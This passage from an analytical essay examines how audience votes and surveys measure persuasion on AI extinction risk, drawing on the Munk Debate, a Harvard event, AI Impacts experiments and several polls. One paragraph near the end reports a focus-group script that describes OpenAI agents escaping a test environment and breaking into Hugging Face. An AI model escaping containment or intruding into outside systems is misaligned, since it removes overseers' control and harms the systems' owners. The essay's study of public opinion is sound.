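A net swing can be misleading about which side was more persuasive. In *Winning a Debate*, O'Connell collected results from 88 debates in the Intelligence Squared series, which has recorded how individual audience members changed their votes since 2012. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, support for the motion fell from 57% to 56% and opposition rose by ten points, so the opponents won. But the supporters converted 44% of the people who began on the other side, while the opponents converted 26%. The supporters also won over a larger share of the undecided. O'Connell found six debates in which the official winner was less persuasive with both the undecided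 and those who began on the other side.

In seven of the 88 debates, at least 60% of the audience favoured the motion at the start, and the debaters supporting it lost six of them. Seven debates are too few to establish a rule, and O'Connell saw no similar pattern when the opponents began far ahead. But according to Econlib, the economist Robin Hanson also found that defending an initially unpopular position was among the strongest predictors of victory. LeCun and Mitchell were defending such a position.

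### Swings at other Munk Debates

Three points is a modest swing for the series. Up to November 2026, 32 other public Munk Debates had a recorded swing. The swing was larger in 19 of them, smaller in 12 and the same in one. The median was six points, and the largest was 28.

The vote at the November 2022 media debate is an example of a decisive result. The Varsity (2022) reported that the share of the audience who thought people should trust the mainstream media fell from 52% to 33%. The audience was almost evenly divided at the start, so if both sides had been equally persuasive, the total would have moved by less than half a point. A 19-point fall is also hard to attribute to chance or to a slight difference in who replied.

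Whether people say they might change their minds is a poor guide to whether they will. The AI audience said it was more open to persuasion than the media audience did, but its net movement was much smaller. Many people may have switched in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. Or they may have said they were open to persuasion because few people like to call themselves closed-minded.

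A third example is a 2018 debate, where the voting system also failed. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, argued against the writer David Frum that the future of Western politics was populist. At the start 28% agreed, and at the end the organisers announced that 57% did. Audience members questioned the figure, and HuffPost Canada reported that the corrected result showed no change. The operator had instead displayed the answers to a question about whether people were open to changing their minds. Griffiths told HuffPost Canada (2018) that this was the series' first real-time electronic vote and that it had previously used paper ballots.

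### What nobody asked

The ballot had one question, about the motion. Nobody asked audience members whether they thought a superintelligence would understand a request, or whether they found Mitchell's argument about this convincing.

The vote does not show how many people accepted the misunderstanding objection. Someone could fully accept it and still vote for the motion, because a superintelligence that understood every instruction could help a terrorist. Someone could also reject it but vote against the motion because superintelligence seemed centuries away.

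The result also combines the effects of everything said in the debate. Mitchell's objection might have won ten points for her side while other parts of its case lost seven, or it might have lost two points while LeCun's engineering examples gained five. The swing would be three points in both cases, so even a perfect count of the ballots would not have shown how persuasive the objection was.

### A better survey at Harvard

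Greg Kestin and Nate Soares ran a public event on AI risk and measured changes of opinion much more carefully than was done at the Munk Debate (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, March 2026). They asked the audience the same questions before and after and matched each person's answers. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

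About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, instead of voting yes or no.

After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose eight points, from 57% to 65%, whereas the Toronto audience moved three points away from concern.

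Because Kestin and Soares had matched the answers, they could show that such lopsided changes were very unlikely to be due to chance. By using ranges, they also detected changes that a yes-or-no vote would miss. A person in Toronto whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% might have kept supporting the motion, since a 20% chance of catastrophe is still a threat.

Differences between the two events make it unsafe to credit the Harvard result to better arguments. Soares faced a questioner, whereas Tegmark and Bengio faced two opponents who were trying to win. People who attend a talk with that title may be unusually receptive, and some may have felt obliged to report more concern afterwards. The matched results leave out about half the audience, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

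Newcomers' estimates moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. One of Kestin's questions was whether language models might be easier to align because learning from human data may help them interpret human goals and values better. This closely resembles Mitchell's objection, and the researchers suggest that questions like it may have meant more to the experts. But two experts are too few to support any explanation, and the survey had no separate question about this argument.

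Kestin and Soares also mention a poll from July 2023, a month after the debate, in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Toronto's opening vote, a similar share, 67%, supported the motion, so the audience may not have been unusually worried for the time.

People can regard something as a threat without thinking it likely, so a question about likelihood gets a very different answer. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

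### Testing one argument at a time

Researchers can measure the effect of a single argument by showing it to people on its own. The research group AI Impacts did this with about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument that it might, and then gave a new estimate. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average estimate rose by only 1.3 points.

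In an earlier round, each argument came with a short list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. If brief objections can lower readers' estimates, Mitchell's might have had a similar effect on listeners. But only 40 people took part in the earlier round, and they saw no replies to the objections.

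The survey, a project AI Impacts described as small and scrappy, also gives reason to distrust people's reports of what persuades them. As a control, the researchers included an "argument" that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, which has no obvious connection to extinction. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant called an argument quite compelling, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

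The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. One LessWrong commenter accused Tegmark of appealing to authority in Toronto, and if he did, he may have gained little from it. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious got similar results from focus groups in which people reacted to messages as they heard them. Warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

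In August the firm replaced those warnings with an account of OpenAI agents escaping a test environment and breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The firm had also changed other parts of the script and gives no figures for the effect, so nobody can tell how much of it came from the story. Still, Tegmark and Bengio had no such incident to describe in 2023, when Mitchell told the audience that there was no evidence.

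Warnings about extinction also seem to be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. But the study was designed to find messages that would mobilise people, and someone can believe a warning without wanting to campaign about it.

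None of these experiments tested the misunderstanding objection. It is not among the counterarguments in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The closest one is that AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for people. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with nine statements based on common objections from interviews with AI researchers. Mitchell's misunderstanding objection was not one of them, but 42% of the experts agreed with another of her points, that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

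Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Von Wendt wanted Tegmark and Bengio to build their case on that idea, but they would have had to explain it to the audience from the beginning.

To test the objection properly, researchers would randomly assign people to watch the debate with or without Mitchell's remarks about misread requests. Everyone would then vote on the motion and say whether they expected a superintelligence to understand what people want and to act on it. If the objection shifted the vote by three percentage points, the researchers would need about 3,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could watch a version in which Tegmark replies that a machine might understand what people want and not care.
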